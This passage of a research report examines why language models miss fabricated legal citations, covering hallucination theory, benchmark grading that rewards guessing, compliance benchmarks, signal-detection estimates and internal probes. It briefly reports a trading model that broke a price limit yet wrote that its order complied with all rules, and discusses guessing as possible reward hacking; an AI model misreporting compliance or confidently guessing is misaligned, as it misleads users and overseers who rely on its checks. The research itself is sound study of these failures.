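A model could avoid those errors by answering "I'm not sure", but it would have to detect that it had found no match, and its confidence may not drop when that happens. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on naturally occurring questions, some of which rested on a false assumption. The models' confidence in their answers scored 0.49 to 0.58 at separating those questions from sound ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These were not legal questions, but the result suggests that a model could answer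 the question about charities as fluently as any other.

Rejecting a fabrication is sometimes easier than recalling the right answer. A model can reject the claim that Article 34 of the GDPR sets the 72-hour deadline if it has learned either what Article 34 covers or that the deadline is in Article 33. The GDPR has 99 articles, and a model that has learned 60 of them would have learned at least one of two randomly chosen articles 85% of the time. It could therefore succeed more often at rejecting claims that cite the wrong article than at answering ordinary questions.

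The unknown articles can also cause false alarms. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) tested several ways of making models reject false assumptions, on four benchmarks of general and medical questions. As models got better at questions with false assumptions, they consistently got worse at questions with true ones, because the fact-checking step often rejected assumptions it couldn't verify. In the example, that would mean rejecting some of the 39 real articles the model never learned.

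### What the theory of hallucination proves

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a link between producing errors and failing to recognize them. The theorem is about base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. It divides all plausible statements into valid ones (V) and errors (E), and assumes that the training text contains no errors. The proof uses a test in which half the statements come from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked uniformly at random.

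Nobody asks the model anything in this test. It "accepts" a statement if its probability of writing that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is:

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V| / |E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the training distribution. It measures calibration at that one threshold, and ordinary training on text tends to make it small.

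The factor of two comes from how the test is built. Errors make up half of the test, so each of the |E| errors makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. If the model accepts an error, it also writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice the error's share of the test. Valid statements that the model rejects also add to the errors it writes. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements, as a group, about the right total probability, but the valid ones get very little of it, so errors must get the rest.

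The version of the theorem that covers questions can be applied to article numbers. In a 99-article law, each question has 98 wrong numbers and two valid replies, the right number and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong replies, |V| / |E|, is about 2%. A base model that misclassified 20% of the test statements would give wrong answers at least 38% of the time, minus δ.

The same formula limits how often a model that answers well can misclassify statements. If that base model gave wrong answers only 5% of the time and δ were zero, it could misclassify at most 3.5% of the statements. A calibrated base model that answers well must therefore also classify well, which seems to contradict the title of this section.

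The guarantee doesn't cover an assistant that a lawyer asks to check a memo, because the theorem concerns the probability that a model writes a statement, not how it replies when asked whether the statement is true. Further training can also make δ large. An assistant that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it could be useless as a classifier. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, says that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated" in this sense because they should not hallucinate.

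The test statements are also unlike real fabrications. Most randomly chosen article numbers are far from the right one, but the models in Alrajeh's study were often off by one. The theorem also concerns average error over questions like those in the training data. If traps are rare there, a model could fail all of them with little effect on its average error.

A second theorem covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Article numbers in an obscure law are partly like this, although the order of the law's subjects gives some clues. Fabricated references are harder to explain this way, because models produce them even though publications are usually mentioned many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably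 than a database does. The same could be true of article numbers.

### Grading that rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues argue that many of these errors survive the further training meant to remove them because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade this way. A model that could narrow the source of a rule down to five neighboring articles would gain 0.2 points on average by picking one at random, but the user would get a wrong citation four times out of five.

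They propose stating a penalty in the question. If t is the confidence at which the model should start answering, a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is p then has this expected score:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The average score for answering is positive only when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than t, the confidence threshold. When t is 75%, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, so a random guess among five articles would lose 2.2 points on average.

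The *Nature* version tests how such a rule would affect developers' incentives. Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models 4,326 factual questions, with and without a safeguard that has the model answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagree. The safeguard reduced errors, but it also lowered the accuracy of all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who cared about accuracy rankings would therefore leave the safeguard out. When the question stated a rule equivalent to losing one point per error, the safeguard raised all four models' scores, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

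Changing the training reward can also change a model's behavior. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-8B with a reward that gave full credit for admitting uncertainty. The model then abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, and its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It abstained mainly on questions it would have gotten wrong.

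Stating the rule in the prompt may have less effect. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The four leading models in the *Nature* test did abstain more as the threshold rose, so the failure to respond to it may be a weakness of small models. However, at the higher thresholds, all four still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

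Another objection is commercial. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* describes a possible chatbot that says "I don't know" to 30% of queries. That would probably bother casual users more than compliance staff, for whom a wrong article number can be expensive. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the more basic point that even a well-calibrated model may have to refuse a prohibitive share of questions to become highly reliable. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing ability and bad incentives as causes but don't separate the two experimentally.

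The incentive argument explains well why a model names an article in reply to a trap, since most exam questions have an answer and a guess may earn a point. It explains less well why a model accepts a false citation when asked whether it is genuine or fabricated, because that answer earns nothing even under ordinary grading.

### Sound verdicts and missed errors

Models can judge compliance well when they are given the law. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. Three people with legal training scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for compliance with one article of the EU's AI Act. Ten models then scored each excerpt on the same scale, using the same article.

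Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed most closely with the median expert score (kappa 0.863) and came within one point of it on all but seven excerpts. The weakest model, o3 mini, had a kappa of 0.624. The experts agreed only moderately among themselves, so a model should not be expected to match them perfectly.

The models differed more in leniency than in their ability to rank the excerpts. GPT-4o and GPT-5 ranked them about equally well, with correlations to the experts of 0.842 and 0.838, but GPT-4o's scores averaged 0.46 points too high and GPT-5's 0.07 points too low. OpenAI's o3 mini scored 54.2% of the excerpts above the expert median and only 1.7% below it. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical", it became less lenient but its other results got worse. A lenient model will pass documents that break the law even if it ranks them well.

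Nobody in that study asked whether the supplied article was the right one or had been altered, so close agreement with experts doesn't show that a model would notice a false rule. Sadhu and colleagues came closer to testing this when they replaced a rule with one from another area of regulation, which amounts to supplying a false authority. The swap rarely changed the verdict. The models were prompted only for a verdict, so they had no good opportunity to object, but a user reading it would have had no warning that the rule was wrong.

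That insensitivity depends on the material. When Sadhu and colleagues made the same three changes to a set of contract questions, Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict 31.8% of the time, compared with 8.1% on the compliance cases. The model was also less accurate on the contracts, at 78.6% compared with 90.9%. The contract questions probably required closer reading of the supplied text.

A persuasive explanation can make a model worse at checking. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading simulation in which software rejects any order that breaks the rules. Four models judged whether each of 256 orders placed by DeepSeek V4 Pro was acceptable. The software had rejected half of these orders, and the table shows how often each model approved a rejected one.

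| Model | Rules, account and order | With the trader's explanation | With the explanation and an instruction to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 6.3% | 14.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5% | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.3% | 17.6% | 17.0% |

Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of the 128 orders it should have rejected without the explanation and 19 with it. When Luo and colleagues also told it to check explicitly, it approved only two. It never rejected a valid order under any of these conditions, so it didn't improve just by rejecting orders indiscriminately. For the other three models, the changes were small enough to be due to chance. All the mistakes involved cash, holdings or limits on borrowing, so at least some were probably failures of arithmetic. But Claude Fable could clearly catch most of these errors, even though it didn't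 always do so.

In one of the original orders, the trading model similarly stated a rule but did not follow it. It noted that a stock had risen 15.4%, well past a 10% daily limit, then tried to sell at that price and wrote that the order complied with all the rules.

A model may also be less likely to challenge a false claim when the question takes it for granted. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) gave one small model, Minerva-7B, the same 25 facts in different wordings, with an invitation to correct any error. The falsehood persisted in 18 of 25 answers when the question presupposed it, but in only three when the prompt stated it as a separate premise. The model correctly answered all 20 control questions, which had true premises. The test covered only one model and a small set of facts, but it is the most direct evidence here that wording alone can stop a model from using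 what it knows.

Models are especially likely to miss a false premise when it helps them finish the task. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) added unsupported statements to school math problems. All four models tested flagged a statement much less often when it could be used to calculate an answer. The models were not told to reject such statements, and accepting what a user says is reasonable in ordinary conversation. But if a user asks when a regulatory report is due under a fabricated 96-hour rule, a model that accepts the rule can use it to calculate a wrong date.

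### Do the two skills rise together?

Detection might still mostly improve as models improve, with these failures as exceptions, and some results are consistent with that. In *MultiHoax* (2025), a set of general-knowledge questions with false premises, accuracy ranged from 6.6% for a small DeepSeek model to 47.7% for a Claude model. GPT-5 was also far better than the smaller models at checking court briefs, with or without tools.

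Studies that measure both skills find a weaker relationship between them. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tested 11 models on questions about long texts, after removing the correct answers to some of the questions. The models' accuracy ranged from 43% to 76%, and the share of unanswerable questions they still answered ranged from 17% to 100%, but the models ranked differently on the two measures. Two Gemini models differed by 0.3 points in accuracy and 42 points in false answers. The answer format also had a large effect. When the list included a "none" option, every model gave fewer false answers, but ten of the 11 also abstained more often on questions that did have an answer.

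*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) compared 13 models. Those with better answer scores gave fewer false answers to unanswerable questions (a correlation of −0.59), but largely because the answer score included credit for correct abstentions. When the answer score covered only answerable questions, the correlation was −0.28, which could be chance. With only 13 models, a standard 95% interval runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.3, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible.

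There is less evidence from regulation. Across 100 combinations of model and subject area, Sadhu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.19 between a model's accuracy and how often its verdicts changed when the rule changed. In the trading simulation, models placed orders in one task and looked for market manipulation in another.

| Model | Its own orders that the software rejected | F1 at spotting manipulation |
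|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 60.6% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 70.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 70.9% |

Of the three models, Astra broke the fewest rules but was the worst at spotting manipulation, while Kimi broke the most and was the best by a small margin. Three models are far too few to establish a negative relationship between following rules and spotting manipulation, and the comparison is also unfair. Astra placed no orders in many of its sessions, which kept its rejection rate low, and Kimi reached its F1 partly by flagging so much that about 40% of its flags were wrong.

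The best evidence that answering correctly and detecting fabrications improve together comes from comparing laws. The three models Alrajeh tested were much better on the GDPR than on the Saudi law, both at naming the right article and at abstaining on traps, so knowing more about a law probably helps with both tasks. But models with similar accuracy can still differ greatly in detection, so a high score on ordinary questions is a poor reason to trust a model to check for fabrications.

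## Is weak detection a gap in knowledge or a failure of calibration?

The main explanations for weak detection are gaps in knowledge and failures of calibration. A model that never learned what the law contains has nothing to compare a citation with. When a model does have some information suggesting that a citation is wrong, poor calibration can lead it to accept the citation too readily or report much more confidence than it should. The evidence suggests that both problems are common and often occur together. On Saudi data protection law, for example, models could not recall most of the article numbers and were highly confident in the wrong ones they gave.

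The two problems have different remedies. A compliance team can address a knowledge gap by giving the model the text of the law. The team can address a calibration failure by requiring stronger evidence before the model accepts a citation, or by finding a better measure of doubt than the model's reported confidence.

### What each explanation predicts

If knowledge is the problem, a model should mostly miss fabrications about little-documented laws, and most of these errors should disappear when it is given the text of the law. If calibration is the problem, the model should often be confident when it is wrong. It should also miss fewer fabrications when researchers change its threshold for flagging a fabrication or the way it reports uncertainty, without giving it new information about the law.

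Any model catches more fabrications if it flags more of everything, so better detection after a change of threshold is evidence of a calibration failure only if the model also makes fewer errors overall, counting false alarms as well as misses.

The gap between Saudi law and the GDPR fits the knowledge explanation. There is weaker evidence that supplying the text fixes the problem. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), OpenAI's o3 hallucinated 30.8% of the laws and precedents it cited in its exam answers, and 22.8% when the prompt also included the law. If missing knowledge were the only cause, we would expect a larger drop. But supplying statutes would not stop a model from inventing precedents, and the models in the study hallucinated 66.9% of the precedents they mentioned, compared with 14.8% of the laws. The study also measures how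 often models write false citations, not how well they detect them.

### Measuring sensitivity and threshold separately

Signal detection theory, a set of methods that psychologists use to study perception and memory, can separate the two problems. Suppose that a model gives each claim a score for how well supported it seems, and accepts every claim that scores above its threshold. Supported claims score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. If H is the share of supported claims that the model accepts, and F is the share of unsupported claims that it accepts, then:

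d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(98%) is about 2. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average scores of the two groups. A model with a d′ of 0 is guessing. With equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims and the best possible threshold, a model with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time, and one with a d′ of 3 is right 93% of the time. The value c is the threshold's position. It is 0 midway between the groups, negative when the model accepts claims too readily, and positive when it rejects them too readily. The formulas assume that both groups of scores follow bell curves with the same spread.

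These formulas suit PARCEL, the benchmark in which models judge claims about a New York court decision they have been given. Demir and Canbaz do not report d′ or c, so the values below were calculated for this report from their rounded figures. H covers supported claims, and F covers claims the decision does not address.

| Model | Supported claims accepted (H) | Not-found claims accepted (F) | d′ | c |
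|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 99% | 8.3% | 3.7 | −0.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 99% | 9.6% | 3.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% | 12.6% | 3.5 | −0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98% | 13.4% | 3.2 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 48.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 |

The table omits the two Gemini models because they accepted nearly all the supported claims. Their H rounds to 100%, for which z is infinite.

All five models have nearly the same threshold, and all accept claims somewhat too readily. Llama stands out because of its low sensitivity. If its threshold were strict enough that it accepted only 9.6% of the not-found claims, as GLM-4.7 does, the formulas imply that it would also reject about 52% of the supported ones. Telling Llama to be stricter would therefore mostly replace false acceptances with false rejections.

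A gap in legal knowledge can't explain Llama's result either, because the prompt contained the whole decision. Llama's weakness is also specific to absent claims, since its d′ rises to 2.9 when F is the share of refuted claims it accepted (4.4%).

These values are approximate. A rounded H of 99% could be from 98.5% to 99.5%, which puts GLM-4.7's d′ between about 3.5 and 3.9. The models also chose among three labels, while the formulas assume a choice between accepting and rejecting. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the gap between Llama and the other models.

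In other tests, models differ mostly in their threshold. In Demir's separate test of missing holdings, where the right answer was sometimes "none of these", the decision model Jev 1.14 and Claude Haiku 5.5 had almost the same d′ (1.2 and 1.1), but Jev caught 69.9% of the missing holdings and Haiku only 18.9%. This difference comes mostly from the threshold, c, which is about −0.1 for Jev and −1.4 for Haiku. With Jev's threshold, Haiku would catch about 68% of the missing holdings, but its false-alarm rate would rise from 2.6% to about 28%. Calibration therefore explains most of the difference between these two models, but better calibration would not make either a good detector.

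### High confidence in wrong Saudi citations

Alrajeh recorded the models' confidence in their answers about the GDPR and the Saudi law. Fabricated citations had an average confidence of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 91.1% had a confidence of at least 0.8. But on the ordinary Saudi questions, no model was right more than about 40% of the time when it named an article. A well-calibrated model would have reported much lower confidence.

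Missing knowledge can explain why the models didn't give the right number, but not why they confidently gave a wrong one instead of answering "unsure". Training that rewards guesses may partly explain these confident wrong answers.

Correct responses had an average confidence of 0.95 and incorrect ones 0.84. The incorrect responses include cases where a model abstained even though an article existed, which may be why their average is lower than the average for fabrications alone. Alrajeh concludes that no confidence cutoff could screen out the fabrications without also rejecting most of the correct answers.

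That is probably right, but the averages don't prove it. If every correct answer had a confidence of 0.95 and every fabrication 0.91, a cutoff of 0.93 would separate them perfectly. Alrajeh reports that the two distributions overlap too much for this, but doesn't measure the overlap. The comparison also mixes the two laws. Most of the correct answers were about the GDPR and most of the fabrications were about Saudi law, so even a clear gap might only show that the models were less confident about Saudi law in general, which wouldn't help a user identify which Saudi citations are wrong.

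On the yes-or-no questions in the same benchmark, the models confirmed 57.7% of the true pairings of an article with a subject and 19.2% of the false ones. This gives a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 1.1 and a threshold (c) of roughly +0.3. Sensitivity was low, and the models were slightly too reluctant to accept a pairing, so a lenient threshold does not explain the weak detection on these direct questions. With about 52 responses of each kind, the 95% interval for d′ is roughly 0.5 to 1.6. The figures also combine three models and both laws, and sensitivity was probably much higher for the GDPR.

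### Real and invented court cases in 2024

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) shows both problems in a single model. It asked four models, all now long out of date, whether particular US federal cases were real. The fake cases had plausible names and citations, such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*, 656 F.3d 262. The table covers federal appeals court cases, and the d′ and c values are again new calculations.

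| Model | Real cases accepted (H) | Fake cases accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.3% | 3.4% | 2.5 | +0.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.7% | 79.9% | 1.9 | −1.8 |
| PaLM 2 | 97.5% | 67.4% | 1.5 | −1.2 |
| Llama 2 | 84.3% | 0.0% | – | – |

GPT-3.5 accepted four out of five fake cases, even though its d′ of 1.9 means that it had a good deal of information about which cases were real. With the same sensitivity and a threshold midway between the two groups, it would have accepted about 83% of the real cases and 17% of the fake ones. Most of its errors on fake cases therefore look like a calibration failure. The estimate of d′ is rough, because z changes quickly when a rate is as close to 100% as GPT-3.5's H.

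GPT-3.5 also seems to have had a knowledge gap. Its d′ was about 2.2 for Supreme Court cases, 1.9 for appeals court cases and 1.2 for federal trial court cases, which are generally less well known. A lenient threshold can't explain that decline, because d′ measures how well the model separated the two groups regardless of its threshold.

Dahl and colleagues attribute the good results of GPT-4 and Llama 2 on fake cases to a tendency to deny that any case exists. GPT-4's positive c is consistent with this. Llama 2's results fit less well, since it accepted 84.3% of the real appeals court cases and none of the fake ones. It may have spotted the fakes from simple cues, such as their invented company names. But Llama 2 rejected every real case when the prompt included three worked examples, so this small change had apparently moved its threshold to an extreme.

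The study also used two kinds of false-premise question. One asked what a judge had argued in a dissent the judge never wrote, and the other asked what year a Supreme Court case was overruled when it never had been. GPT-4 accepted 84.2% of the false dissents in appeals court cases and 53.1% of the false overrulings. When asked directly whether fake appeals court cases existed, it had accepted only 3.4% of them. The questions require different knowledge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. Llama 2 accepted at most 2.7% of the false premises, but it often avoided them by denying that the real case or judge existed, which the researchers counted as a success.

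To measure calibration, Dahl and colleagues did not ask for a confidence score. They asked each question ten more times with some randomness, and used the share of answers that matched the model's standard answer as its confidence. They then calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = E[ |X − E(Y | X)| ]

Here X is the confidence, and Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. All four models were overconfident.

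| Model | Hallucination rate | Calibration error | Calibration error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58% | 0.190 | 0.033 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| PaLM 2 | 72% | 0.057 | 0.049 |
| Llama 2 | 88% | 0.421 | 0.035 |

GPT-4 gave the fewest wrong answers but was less well calibrated than GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, so knowing more about the law did not guarantee better calibration. Rescaling the confidence scores to match past accuracy removed most of the calibration error for GPT-4 and Llama 2. For Llama 2, however, rescaling moved every score to between 0 and 0.3, so a user would learn that the model was usually wrong but get little help finding its correct answers.

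### Do models have better information than they report?

The clearest sign of a calibration failure would be a signal inside a model that separates true from false citations when the model's stated confidence does not. Researchers look for such signals in the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes between reading the prompt and writing each word. They often train a small classifier, called a probe, on those numbers. The studies below usually report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

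In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found internal signals of familiarity in three small models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In each model, one pattern of activity appeared almost only for known names and another almost only for unknown ones. The unknown-name pattern appeared for an invented player, Wilson Brown, and for "20 Angry Men", an altered film title.

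These patterns also affected the models' behavior. When the researchers artificially strengthened the unknown-name pattern in Gemma 2 2B, it refused to answer almost every question about unknown names, and even a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name pattern made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss. But when they asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it still leaned toward "yes". So the model contained information about which names it didn't know, but its direct answer did not reflect that information well. The researchers did not compare the signal with a numerical confidence score.

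In *DRIFT* (2026), Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues took another approach, training probes to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. They tested Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on three sets of general-knowledge questions and one set of multiple-choice questions on professional and academic subjects. The probes had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.87 from the question alone and 0.76 to 0.94 with the answer included. A method that compares the meanings of several sampled answers scored 0.58 to 0.81.

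*DRIFT* reports results from the best-performing layer for each test, which somewhat inflates its main scores. But with one fixed layer in Qwen2.5, most of the probes trained on one set of questions and tested on another still scored 0.72 to 0.88. *DRIFT* does not test stated confidence, so it can't show that the probes perform better than stated confidence does.

Bhatnagar and colleagues also explain that their method can detect missing knowledge but not errors learned from incorrect training data. This is a serious limit for regulations, because if a model learned Article 32 of the Saudi law before its repeal and remembers the text accurately, a probe may find no internal uncertainty.

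### Comparisons with stated confidence

Several newer studies directly compare internal signals with stated confidence, and the internal signals do better. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes beat stated confidence in all three subject areas tested. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.044 for a probe on a forecasting model and 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. When that model stated a probability of 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time.

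Stated confidence may partly measure something other than correctness. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which stated confidence predicted whether a model would keep its answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), stated confidence mainly reflected whether an answer looked plausible. If the same is true in law, it would explain the high confidence in the Saudi fabrications, because a real article number from the right part of the law looks plausible even when it is wrong.

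A model may also have stored information that it can't retrieve on request. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models the definition of a word and asked for the word. The models failed to produce some words in 21 attempts, but could pick out most of these from four options. For the English words among them, giving the first letter raised the success rate by 50 percentage points compared with trying again. In one case, Qwen2.5 72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times, but gave the correct word, "unilateralism", in all 20 attempts when given the letter "u".

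A model that answers wrongly may therefore still have the knowledge, although the models could have worked out some words from the definition and the letter. The models' stated confidence was no better than chance at separating the words they could name from those they could not. Every signal computed from the models themselves separated the two groups, and two were available before the model wrote anything.

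These signals did not reliably show whether a model would recognize a word it had failed to name. A probe could also succeed just by measuring how hard each question is. A legal probe with that weakness might only detect that questions about Saudi law are hard, which would be useful as a general warning but would not identify the false citations.

### A threshold failure and a true absence of knowledge

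In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) offer a way to tell these problems apart. They asked the very small model Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from premises in the prompt. The model answered "yes" for all 1,200 conclusions, though only half were valid. But a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96.

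Most of that information was already in the model's output. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Qwen3-0.6B always gave "yes" a higher probability than "no", but the margin was larger when the conclusion was valid, and it distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. When the researchers required a larger margin before counting an answer as "yes", accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. They had set this cutoff using problems with different logical structures, so it was not fitted to the test items. Including four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy nearly as much.

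This is a clear threshold failure, but it may matter less in larger models. Qwen3-4B was right 93.2% of the time without correction, and a new threshold did not improve that. The study did not test any model with more than eight billion parameters.

In another test from the same study, Qwen3-0.6B had to track an ant's position through four to six moves on a grid. It again answered "yes" every time, but here the output margin had an AUC of only 0.54 and the probe 0.58. The model had apparently not worked out the answer, so a new threshold could not have fixed its errors.

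Probes can also succeed for the wrong reason. When the researchers removed the premises from the logic problems, a probe still had an AUC of 0.82, because many invalid conclusions sounded implausible on their own. In a legal test, a probe might similarly learn to associate phrases such as "every company, without exception" with false statements, without using any knowledge of the law.

### Whether these signals carry over to law

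None of these studies tests whether a model has an internal signal that a legal provision is fabricated. Two papers on other legal tasks come closer. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) uses probes to look for 26 fact patterns that lawyers consider important in trade-secret disputes, and *Peeking Inside LLMs* (2026) uses internal signals to make legal classification more reliable. But recognizing a fact pattern in a supplied text is very different from recognizing that a cited article does not exist.

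The familiarity signals that Ferrando and colleagues found seem more likely to help a model detect invented court cases than invented provisions. An invented case usually has an unfamiliar name, as an invented basketball player does. But "Article 34" is familiar because it occurs in many laws, and the law's name may be familiar even if the model has learned little about its contents. A familiarity signal could then even make the model more likely to answer.

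### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Existing studies mostly test knowledge, stated confidence and internal signals on different questions. An experiment could distinguish the explanations by measuring all of them on the same items:

1. Choose several well-documented laws and several little-documented ones, matched as closely as possible for length, age and structure.
2. Pair each article with its real subject, and also with the subject of a neighboring article.
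3. Ask the model whether each pairing is correct, and ask for its confidence.
4. Record the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no", and train a probe on its hidden states.
5. Set a new threshold using half of the laws, and test it and the probe on the other half.
6. Repeat every question with the text of the article in the prompt.

The pattern of results would point to a cause:

| Result | Likely cause |
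|---|---|
| The yes and no probabilities separate true from false pairings, and a new threshold corrects most of the answers | A badly placed threshold |
| The answers are mostly right, but stated confidence is no lower for the wrong ones, although the probabilities are | Poor reporting of doubt |
| Only the probe separates the pairings | Information that the model does not use in its answer |
| Nothing separates them until the model gets the text | A knowledge gap |
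| Nothing separates them even with the text | Weak reading |

A model could show one pattern for the GDPR and another for Saudi law, or a mix of both for a single law. The effect of a new threshold should also hold across different wordings of the question. In the logic test, a threshold that Villuri and colleagues set for one wording worked only partly for others.

The experiment would need many more items than Alrajeh's benchmark has. The margin of error on a d′ of 1 is about ±0.5 with about 50 true and 50 false pairings, and about ±0.16 with 500 of each. The Saudi law has only 43 articles, so each group would need about a dozen laws of that size, or several questions on each article.

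The probe requires access to a model's hidden states. Without that access, researchers would have to leave out the probe, but they could estimate the probabilities by asking each question repeatedly, as Dahl and colleagues did.

Even matched laws will differ in ways other than how much text about them was in the model's training data, so a stronger experiment would change the model's knowledge directly. Researchers could train one copy of an openly available model further on the text of an obscure law, and train another copy to express doubt using questions about unrelated laws. If the main problem is missing knowledge, the first copy's d′ on the obscure law should rise. If the model already has the information but its stated confidence doesn't reflect it, the second copy's confidence should fall much more for false pairings than for true ones.

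## Why do scores differ so much from one model to the next?

The best way to find out why models score so differently is to change one thing in one model and see whether its score changes. Researchers have done this for several possible causes. But part of the difference comes from the tests, since a model that leads on one test of legal fabrications can trail on another.

### Two models in three tests

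Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B were both tested on Alrajeh's data-protection questions, LePhantomCite (US court briefs with planted errors) and PARCEL (claims about New York court decisions).

| Test | Score | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-protection questions, from memory | Accuracy | 71% (58–84%) | 60% (52–68%) |
| LePhantomCite, without tools | F1 | 32.0% ± 4.4 | 20.0% ± 3.7 |
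| LePhantomCite, with tools | F1 | 27.0% ± 3.3 | 30.5% ± 4.0 |
| PARCEL, with the full decision | Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Gemini's 11-point lead on the data-protection questions could be chance, since a standard 95% interval runs from about −3 to +25 points. If the plus-or-minus figures for the court briefs are 95% margins, Gemini's lead there without tools is less likely to be chance, and GPT-OSS's small lead with tools is within the margin of error. The tools clearly changed the gap between the two models, from 12.0 points in Gemini's favor to 3.5 points in GPT-OSS's favor, a swing of 15.5 points with a margin of about 8. This was partly because Gemini more often treated a failed search as proof of fabrication.

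Gemini and GPT-OSS tied on PARCEL but had opposite weaknesses. When Demir and Canbaz swapped one name in a decision for another, Gemini judged 94% of the claims correctly and GPT-OSS 80%. When they added an argument that the court had never discussed, Gemini was right 66% of the time and GPT-OSS 88%. Either model could have come out ahead if PARCEL had included more claims of the kind it judged better.

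These results don't support a single ranking of the two models. They may also describe slightly different systems, because Alrajeh turned off Gemini's ability to reason before answering, which could have raised or lowered its score. On PARCEL, however, Llama 3.3 70B accepted about five times as many not-found claims as GLM-4.7. That gap is too large for differences in setup to explain, so the models themselves must account for most of it.

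### How scoring and prompts change the range

An audit of academic references shows how much the range between models can depend on scoring. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields, including structural engineering and biomedical research. The audit tests whether models produce false academic references, not whether they detect false legal ones. Software compared the 69,557 references with three scholarly databases and scored each match out of 100 on title, authors and year. If any score below 80 counts as fabricated, the fabrication rate ranges from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

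Most of these "fabrications" were probably real publications with errors in the details. Of the references that failed the test, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, and a web check of 75 references in that band found that 71 were genuine. When Naser also accepted references in that band, the range across models narrowed to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and GPT-5 nano fell from second place to fifth. The stricter rule is reasonable for someone who needs an accurate bibliography, but it exaggerates how much the models differ in inventing sources.

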